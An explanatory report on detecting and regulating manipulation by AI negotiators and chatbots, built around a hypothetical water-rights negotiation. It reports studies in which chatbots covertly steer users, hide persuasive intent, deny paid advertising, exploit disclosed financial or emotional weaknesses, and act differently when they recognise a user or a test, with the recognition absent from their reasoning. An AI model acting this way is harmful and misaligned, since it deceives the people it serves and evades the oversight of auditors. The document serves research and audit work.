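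Comparing averages can also hide differences between users. A chatbot that moved half its users up by 3 points and the other half down by 2 would have the same average effect as a poll that moved everyone up by half a point. Hewitt and colleagues warn that two processes can move opinion in the same direction by different mechanisms, and that an AI with better information might rightly move people in the opposite direction from a poll. They advise against training models to match the polls. They also didn't instruct the models to persuade, so the results don't show how a negotiator with a goal would score.

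Nobody has held a deliberative poll on selling Ben's water, but an auditor could run one with representatives from other towns, who would hear cases from the company and the irrigation district, along with an independent valuer's assessment. Suppose the panel's average estimate of the chance that waiting will hurt rises from 30 to 39 percent, while similar people who talk with the negotiator end up at 50 percent. By that standard, the negotiator is moving people 11 points too far. Ben might have good reasons for a different estimate if his town is poorer than the panel members' towns.

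Carroll and colleagues suggest a standard that is easier to apply: how people's preferences would change without the system. They approximate these "natural preference shifts" with a recommender that picks items at random. The further a real recommender moves people's preferences from these shifts, the more closely its designers should investigate it. In the simulations, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed users towards similar preferences and scored 35 percent worse on this measure than one that pursued only immediate engagement.

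For Ben, a random recommender might be a negotiator that describes three past deals drawn at random from the company's file. Comparing it with the company's negotiator would isolate the effect of the company's choice of stories. But an engineer's report that corrected a serious mistake would also take Ben far from his natural course, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their test will penalise some harmless systems. The natural course is also not always good, because Ben's fear might have led him to sign even without the negotiator's messages.

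### What people notice

Research on covert advertising in chatbots suggests that principals often don't know when something was wrong, even though they were present for the whole conversation.

In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot. Some versions worked product recommendations into their answers, with or without a label disclosing the advertising. Between 67 and 88 percent of the people who got advertising noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the label didn't notice it. People rated GPT-4o with unlabelled advertising as more credible than GPT-4o without advertising, and some mistook the product links for sources. When one participant asked, the chatbot denied that anyone was paying it to advertise.

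*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) also measured choices. Its 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each picked a book from a large catalogue, believing they would receive it. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. The identification score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

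| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Identification score | Change in share keeping the book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
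| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Only 22.3 percent of people noticed any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 14.6 percent did when it also hid its intent. The scores for the version with neutral descriptions imply that about 10 percent of its users reported bias too. A company whose negotiator concealed its aims might therefore see barely more complaints than one whose negotiator only listed its preferred option first. Complaints are still worth following up, because people who noticed persuasion usually named the right books.

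Part of the explanation is that the chatbots persuaded by adding caveats to the other books or giving them short, flat descriptions, and rarely by inventing facts. These two tactics were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book. A customer can't easily notice that a book deserved a better description, but an auditor with many transcripts can, because descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer, while the chatbot with no instruction to persuade treated both kinds alike. The equivalent for Ben would be a negotiator that described the lease in half a sentence every time it came up.

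Satisfaction is no better a guide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could disempower users in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations where the potential for this was moderate or severe.

### Showing people the tactics

Smith and colleagues built and tested DISARM, an interface that gives people the information they would otherwise miss. After a chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marks each reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Clicking a reply highlights the relevant words, names the tactic, and explains how it may be affecting the reader and what hidden aim it may serve. A summary shows the number of tagged replies.

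In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI that secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. Those without the interface moved 15.3 points towards that belief on a 100-point scale, and those with it moved 3.3. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). People with the interface also rated the AI's intentions, ethics and reliability much lower, but their confidence in their final beliefs rose by about 11 points, as much as everyone else's.

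People went along with the AI in 40.5 percent of their messages and challenged its motives in under 5 percent. Those who went along more often also moved further towards the harmful belief (correlation 0.28), though they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

The experiment had no honest adviser for comparison, so it doesn't show whether DISARM made people more discerning or only more suspicious. If a tag on an honest engineer's report also cut the report's effect by 12 points, the interface would do Ana some harm. The AI also had instructions to use recognisable tactics, and the experiment tested all the interface's features together.

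The tags also depended on unusual access to the AI's plans. Before each reply, the AI wrote a plan that named its tactic and aim, and the interface displayed the plan's contents. Smith and colleagues first tried to get the tags from the text alone. Two of them tagged 100 replies and agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model's tags hardly matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). An auditor who wanted to protect Ben this way would need the negotiator's plans and would have to trust that they were honest and complete.

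Disclosure is an imperfect test for manipulation, because a message that still works after disclosure may have offered good reasons, or people may not have known what to do with the warning. Some results do fit the theory that disclosure weakens manipulation but not fair influence. The harmful advice lost most of its effect once people could see the tactics, while in *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories. But the chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment influenced people just as much when they knew that a bank with an interest in the outcome had provided it, and the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment made no significant difference.

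Warnings can work even when no one has access to a system's plans. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before the conversation. A regulator could require such a warning now, but it would protect principals and give the auditor no information about any particular message.

### Asking again after full disclosure

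The last column of the table comes from a test of whether people endorsed their choices. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. They then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. Among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. They take this as evidence that most people stood by their choice.

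The evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 30 to 39 percent had kept the book, so a 5-point fall is a net loss of roughly one keeper in seven. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the others. Most importantly, people could swap the book only for a dollar, and someone might prefer the sponsored novel to a dollar but still wish they had picked another novel. Ben might likewise prefer the company's deal to no deal but still wish he had taken the lease, so an auditor should ask him about the lease.

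Disclosure at the end may also affect people less than earlier disclosure would have. Smith and colleagues eventually told all their participants about the AI's manipulative tactics and hidden aim, but those who had gone without the interface did not learn which sentences contained the tactics. Although they lowered their opinion of the advice, they still rated it higher, and were more willing to act on it, than participants who had seen the tags all along.

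Whether Ben says he endorses the deal will also depend on when the auditor asks. By the time the company's file is discovered, the district may have leased water from another town, and people often come to accept a choice they can't undo. He may also regret a deal he made calmly because water prices later rose, or endorse one he made in a panic because they fell. An auditor would learn more by asking him within days, with the file and the highlighted sentence in front of him, before anyone knows how the deal has turned out.

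## Standards that do not need a model of the individual

To measure Ben's reaction, the auditor needs his cooperation and still has to guess what he would have believed without the sentence about the three towns. Under the fifth step of the argument, the auditor can judge something other than the message. The auditor can examine how the negotiator came to send the sentence, which requires the company's software and files but nothing from Ben. Or the auditor can ask, as courts often do, how the sentence would affect a standard person in Ben's position.

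### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. If the water company trained its negotiator to get signatures, and people sign more often when they are frightened, the negotiator had an incentive to frighten them even if nobody at the company noticed.

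A system doesn't always learn the profitable tactic in training, so its incentive alone doesn't show what it does. On this account, a system has intent if it behaves as if it were planning how an action will serve its objective, whether or not it is conscious. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a test under which a system intends an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its objective better. This test distinguishes a negotiator that regularly frightens anxious people from one that did so once by chance.

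Covertness is how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to influence them, and harm is how much worse off they are as a result. Both depend on Ben, because the auditor would have to know what he noticed and what he would otherwise have done. A rough substitute for covertness is how well people in general understand the system. Any substitute for harm would require judging which changes in a person are bad.

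Counting all intentional influence as manipulation is too broad, though some researchers have tried it to avoid those judgements. By that standard, a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises to change what students believe would be manipulative, and so would a negotiator that corrected Ana's misreading of a contract.

### Drawing the incentive and removing it

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of what affects what. It has nodes for the system's decisions, for the rewards it is trained to maximise and for anything else that matters, and arrows show direct effects. Part of the water company's diagram would be:

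message → Ben's fear → signature → reward

A system that makes one decision can have an incentive to control something only if, in a causal diagram, a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) builds on this result. A chain shows that the incentive is possible, but how strong the incentive is depends on how strong each link is.

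To draw this diagram, we only need to know that messages can frighten people and that frightened people sign more readily, not how frightened Ben is. But another chain runs through Ben's understanding of the offer, which every honest salesperson has an incentive to improve, and the diagram doesn't show which chain is objectionable.

Farquhar and colleagues leave that decision to the designers, who mark some parts of the world as "delicate". A state is delicate if it is hard to specify what it should be and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Ben's fear would qualify too, since it is hard to specify how frightened a town's representative should be.

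The designers then change the reward. For each possible action, they calculate the reward that would follow if the delicate state stayed as it would have been under some default action. Influence that works through the delicate state then earns nothing. With invented numbers, the negotiator's options might look like this:

| Message | Chance that Ben signs | Chance with his fear held at its default level |
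|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement of the offer (the default) | 30% | 30% |
| The sentence about the three towns | 60% | 35% |
| Clear explanation of the payment terms | 45% | 45% |

Ordinary training favours the sentence about the three towns. Under the changed reward, the explanation is the best choice.

Designers can estimate the default state by simulating a policy they trust, by assuming a rule for how the state changes on its own, or by freezing it at its starting value. Even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the system's action, so designers don't need an accurate model of Ben. They still need a simulation or extra assumptions to calculate the reward, because experiments alone can't isolate these effects over more than one step.

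Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a simulated recommender system whose users came to like whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to training time. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing an incentive doesn't prevent side effects, so a negotiator trained this way might still frighten Ben with a sentence it chose for the information in it.

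Another of their tests shows a different limit, which is that a retrained agent can still exploit harm it didn't cause. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. The retrained agent goes the long way round, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, a retrained negotiator would have no reason to frighten Ben, but if a newspaper story had already frightened him, the negotiator could still take advantage of his fear by offering him less.

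### Rerunning the negotiator without the weakness

An auditor who has no say in the training can still test whether the finished negotiator would have sent the same message if it had believed the recipient lacked the weakness. The auditor goes back to the point in Ben's chat just before the sentence, deletes the failed sale from the company's file and lets the negotiator continue. A language model's wording is usually partly random, so the auditor has to repeat this many times with each version of the file.

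Suppose the negotiator mentions the three towns in 80 of 100 runs with the failed sale on file, and in 20 of 100 without it. If those rates are accurate, at least 60 of every 80 such messages depended on the entry. The auditor learns this without knowing anything about Ben's mind. The test would work equally well if the company had mistakenly recorded the failed sale under Ana's name, so it suits definitions of manipulation that depend on the sender.

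"Believed" can be defined here in terms of behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which a system believes a claim if it acts as though it observes the claim to be true and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false.

The repetition matters because a single transcript can mislead. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of its transcripts look deceitful, though the program has no aim of deceiving anyone. In experiments with two families of language models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without a deceptive mechanism. Changing what the recipient knew could also change a model's preference for deceiving, and reruns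 can detect that kind of dependence.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, ran a large version of the test on 15 language models acting as companies' chat assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without a goal, then told it to get the customer to take the other one. Some customers disclosed a weakness, such as being very short of money, and others said the opposite. In one scenario, a customer short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to choose the voucher.

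Jiang and colleagues measured targeting by calculating how much the goal increased exploitation of customers who disclosed a weakness, then subtracting the increase for customers who said the opposite. Among nine open models with a plainly stated goal, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for anxiety. Customers who said they didn't understand such things fared slightly better than those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble to push the goal. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed it in at most 2.1 percent of replies, so a hidden goal doesn't always lead to this behaviour.

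They also trained detectors to recognise exploitation from the reply alone. These were right 79 percent of the time on sets where half the replies were exploitative, while language models without special training averaged at most 62 percent. That is a good result from text alone, but a reply counted as exploitative only if it used the disclosed weakness as a reason or as pressure. The sentence about the three towns never mentions Ben's failed sale, so it would give such a detector little evidence of exploitation. A rerun without the entry could still reveal the connection.

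Reruns can also reveal influences that a model's written reasoning leaves out. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) varied who the user appeared to be while keeping the task the same. When the user appeared to be one well-known AI researcher, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 5 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had said. The reasoning mentioned recognising the user in under 1 percent of 14,066 trials with two Claude models. An auditor who read only the negotiator's private reasoning could likewise find no mention of Ben's past and wrongly conclude that it had no influence.

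The test has several weaknesses. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that it is hard to tell whether such a change has altered a model's beliefs or only led it to play a role. A negotiator that recognised an edited file as a test might behave well until the test was over. The company could also give the auditor a different version of the software than the one Ben dealt with.

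Considerate tailoring also produces a difference. If the negotiator dropped the sentence when it saw the failed sale on file, the auditor would find that the file changed the message, but the change would have protected Ben. The auditor therefore has to check whether the weakness led the negotiator to apply more pressure or less.

A negotiator passes the test if it sends the sentence to every town, even if the company chose the sentence because it frightens enough people to be profitable. Deleting an entry also can't remove what the negotiator inferred from the chat, such as a weakness it noticed because Ben's replies got shorter whenever delay came up. To remove that inference, the auditor would have to rewrite Ben's messages or find it inside the model.

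### Reading the model's picture of its user

Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to predict facts about a user from the internal numbers a language model produces as it processes a conversation. Well-known probes from 2024 predicted users' age, gender, education and social class from one model's internal numbers with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) then predicted the same attributes from the wording of the conversations, without any language model, with 92 to 98 percent accuracy. AI systems had written the conversations to display those attributes, so the wording revealed them. The model may still represent its user internally, but the probes' accuracy can't establish that it does.

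Results on real conversations are more modest. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to answer questions about another's internal state. The trained model identified users' gender correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent from asking the other model directly. It matched the other model's own assumption about gender 73 percent of the time. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that probes for users' demographics beat simple guessing only in some of the later layers of the models it examined.

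Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the latest figures in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. For thousands of conversations, they asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including emotional state and whether the user preferred anecdotes or data. Probes then predicted each model's answers from its internal state with about 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 40 percent for probes that received random numbers instead.

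The 80 percent figure measures agreement with what the model said about the user, whether or not that was true. This is the right target for an audit of the sender, which is concerned with what the negotiator assumed about the person. However, Holmov and colleagues did not compare their probes with a classifier that reads only the wording, so Garg's criticism may apply to some of the 80 percent. The probes also cover only attributes that someone thought to ask about, which do not include a collapsed water sale.

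Holmov and colleagues could also edit the picture. Changing an attribute inside the model changed its answer about that attribute in 44 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model, while random edits of the same size did so in 13 to 27 percent. An auditor could use such edits to run the counterfactual test on an inferred weakness, by switching "stressed" to "neutral" and checking whether the negotiator still mentions the three towns. But in the model where the edits worked best, they also changed 37 percent of answers about other attributes, so the auditor couldn't be sure which attribute had mattered. The auditor would also need access to the negotiator's internals, which a company that rents its model from an AI developer may be unable to give.

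### If no wording is neutral

Someone might object that the counterfactual test assumes the negotiator can speak innocently, which a superhuman negotiator can't do. If it can predict how Ben will react to every possible sentence, then whatever it writes moves him in a direction it foresaw, and even choosing a table over a paragraph has a known effect. Either everything it writes is manipulation, or the word no longer distinguishes some messages from others.

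Even if nobody can avoid influencing others, that doesn't excuse choosing to exploit them. A doctor who explains the risks of an operation has to use some wording, and may know how the patient will take each version. Some influence is therefore unavoidable, but people can still blame the doctor for picking the frightening version because a frightened patient will make the choice that suits the hospital.

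Suppose the negotiator has three truthful wordings and predicts that Ben would put the chance that waiting hurts at 40 percent after reading the first, 50 after the second and 63 after the third. The evidence supports 39 percent. A negotiator trying to get a signature will use the third wording, while one trying to give Ben an accurate estimate will use the first. Both predict how Ben will respond, but only the one trying to get a signature uses his misjudgement to do so.

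An auditor can test whether a negotiator chooses its wording to suit the company by reversing the company's interest. Suppose the auditor tells the negotiator that the company now wants Ben to hold out. If its account of the same facts turns from alarming to reassuring, it was choosing its wording to suit the company. Such partiality is normal in a negotiator and doesn't by itself show exploitation. But if its accounts shift more for people with a known weakness than for everyone else, the auditor also has evidence of exploitation.

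The objection does expose a gap in the counterfactual test. A negotiator might send the sentence from a fixed list while predicting that it will panic Ben. It would pass the test because his fear didn't influence its choice. A stricter standard would require a negotiator to correct or withhold any message it expects the recipient to misjudge. This would require more of systems that understand people better, and companies might respond by making sure their negotiators never record such predictions.

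### Average people and targeted groups

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulative output partly by its process, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade people's decisions. An auditor can judge this likelihood without a model of the individual recipient, but has to decide whose reaction to consider.

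Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a court normally asks how a practice would affect an imaginary average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The directive wouldn't protect Ben, because it covers consumers who deal with traders and he is selling on behalf of a town. Its tests still show how judging a practice by its effect on a standard person can help protect someone in his position.

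The average town representative is more like Ana than Ben. The sentence in the earlier example misled 30 percent of representatives, so the company would probably win on an average-person test. That is less certain since *Compass Banca*, a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. A regulator could therefore argue that giving vivid stories too much weight is a common bias, but would still have to show that the sentence was likely to distort a reasonably careful person's choice.

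The directive has a different standard for groups. If a practice targets a particular group, the court considers that group's average member. It does the same if the practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group whose members are especially vulnerable through "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could have foreseen this. Having been through a failed sale is not one of those vulnerabilities, but if the company sent the sentence mainly to people who had, they would be the targeted group. The sentence misled 90 percent of such people in the earlier example, so the company would probably lose if the court judged the sentence by its effect on that group.

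One provision closely matches Ben's case. In deciding whether a trader has used undue influence, a court considers whether the trader knowingly exploited a specific misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The company's briefing file would be strong evidence that it knew of the misfortune. Even then, the court asks whether the practice would significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice.

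American law has a similar structure. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it would consider how a practice affects a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers the effect on a reasonable member of that group. Its examples include terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure.

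Under this test, an auditor could ignore Ben's fear and ask what a reasonable representative would take the sentence to imply. Many would assume that the three towns were typical. If the company had picked them from twelve and most of the others had done well, the sentence would be a misleading half-truth, whoever read it. The company's deal records would be enough to show this. But if the three towns were typical, a reasonable reader would not be misled, and the test would offer Ben little protection.

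### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act protects people in general, so it could cover Ben. Among other practices, Article 5 bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it have been liable since August 2025 to fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

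Ben's fear probably doesn't count as such a vulnerability. The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025 and not binding on courts, say that debt or temporary unemployment can qualify as a specific economic situation. They exclude troubles that anyone may have, such as loneliness, and the memory of a bad deal seems closer to those than to debt.

The ban on manipulative techniques is more promising for him. The guidelines' examples include personalised manipulation, in which a system tailors persuasive messages using someone's personal data or exploits their individual vulnerabilities. The ban applies if the system has either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, so a regulator can rely on prompts, training records and reruns. The guidelines also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended it to use.

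However, the regulator must also show that the distortion leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can fall on others, so the town's loss of a good lease could count. But the regulator would have to establish whether Ben would otherwise have kept the lease, which is the same baseline problem an auditor faces.

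### Trust and independent advice

Contract law has an older way of dealing with influence that nobody can observe. Under the English doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a deal if one side obtained it by abusing its influence over the other. Direct proof is rare, so the courts use a presumption. If someone placed trust and confidence in the other side, and the deal calls for an explanation, the other side has to produce evidence that the decision was free. The House of Lords set out the modern version in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* in 2001.

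In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974), an elderly farmer pledged his house to the bank to support his son's failing business. He had relied on the bank for advice for years, and it never suggested that he get advice from anyone else. The Court of Appeal set the deal aside without having to work out what he had been thinking.

Ben would struggle to use the presumption, because he knew that the negotiator worked for the buyer, and people who bargain at arm's length are not normally in a relationship of trust. A negotiator designed like Therapist 2.0 could change that. If it spent weeks building rapport and encouraged Ben to bring his worries to it, the logs might include his requests for advice. A court could then look at the lease he gave up and put the burden on the company to explain the deal.

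The company could answer with evidence that Ben had independent advice before he signed. A regulator could require such advice for every large deal, since it protects people without anyone modelling them. An adviser would have asked about the lease and about how the company chose its three towns. But the judges in *Etridge* warned that a person can understand a deal completely and still act under another's influence, so Ben might agree with the adviser's explanation and sign anyway.

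American courts have also set aside deals that resulted from excessive pressure on a susceptible person. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California court considered a teacher who resigned when his superiors came to his home after he had gone about 40 hours without sleep. The court listed signs of over-persuasion, such as an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, the absence of independent advisers, and extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay. The negotiator's sentence about the three towns concerns the consequences of delay. One calm sentence is hardly extreme, but an auditor could count how often the negotiator raised the subject with Ben and compare that with Ana's log. The case also requires proof that the person was susceptible, so Ben would still have to explain how the failed sale had affected him.

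### When the targeted group is one person

Tailoring messages to individuals undermines any standard that relies on a typical person. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cites the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that reasonable-person tests no longer work when a company aims a message at one person at a specific point in their day. The company may also generate so many versions that it can't monitor them all or recover them when a court asks.

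The more facts a negotiator uses to choose its messages, the harder it is to find enough people who share them all. Suppose it uses ten yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether they have been through a failed sale and whether they face an election this year. Ten such facts divide people into 1,024 groups, which we can assume are equal in size. To detect an effect of 5 points in one group, an auditor would need 608 people from it and would have to search through about 620,000 representatives to find them. Detecting an effect of 24 points takes only 28 people, but finding them would still mean searching through about 29,000 representatives, and no river has that many towns.

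The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the consumer directive allows the standard person for a highly personalised practice to be the single individual who received it. In principle, that is the right comparison for someone like Ben, but a court would then have to ask how the sentence would affect a reasonable person with Ben's history, worries and alternatives. To answer that, it would need most of the recipient model that the standard person was supposed to replace.

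The more a negotiator's messages depend on personal facts, the more they will change when an auditor alters those facts, so the counterfactual test is strongest for highly personalized messages. It is weakest when everyone gets the same message, but tests on groups work well in that case.

### The same words for everyone

A regulator could therefore require a negotiator to send everyone the same messages. The negotiator could then no longer target a sentence at the people it will mislead, so a trial on randomly chosen recruits would measure the sentence's average effect on real representatives, provided the recruits resembled them. If the trial showed that the sentence influenced people too much, the auditor could have the company add what happened to the other nine towns that held out, and everyone would receive the correction.

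Requiring identical messages also prevents a negotiator from telling Pat and Oscar contradictory stories about the same fund, or from discouraging Ana and Ben in different cases so that at least one of them signs. But everyone would have to receive the messages at the same stage of the talks. A negotiator that sent the same sentence to all the towns, but sent it to Ben the day before his lease offer expired, would still be tailoring.

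The rule doesn't make messages harmless. The sentence would still mislead some representatives if the company left it unchanged. Ben could be one of them, and he would then lose the same lease, though he could no longer complain that the company had singled him out.

The main drawback of sending everyone the same message is that people need different amounts of explanation. Suppose Ana's council has a water engineer, while Ben has never seen the term "priority date", which determines whose rights come first in a drought. A message that explains the term will waste Ana's time, and one that doesn't may leave Ben agreeing to something he hasn't understood. Strictly identical messages would also prevent the negotiator from answering questions or responding to a counteroffer. The company might lose less than it expects by giving up personalisation, which made AI only slightly more persuasive in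 Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. However, those experiments didn't measure how well people understood what they had read.

A less rigid rule would keep the persuasive content (the reasons, comparisons and warnings) the same for everyone but let prices and answers vary. The company would write its answers in advance, give the same answer to anyone who asked the same thing, and let every principal read the whole set. What Ben saw would depend on his questions, not his file. Trials would still be informative, because recruits could ask those questions too. But if the negotiator could decide which questions counted as the same, it could tailor its messages again, so the auditor would need to check how it matched questions to answers.

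Choi and colleagues suggest a more permissive rule of thumb, that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Ben would presumably endorse a plain definition of "priority date" that the negotiator offered because he seemed unsure of the term, but not a warning that it chose because his last sale had collapsed. The auditor doesn't have to guess, because the company could show each principal which personal facts its negotiator had used and let them object before signing. But this notice would itself remind Ben of the failed sale.
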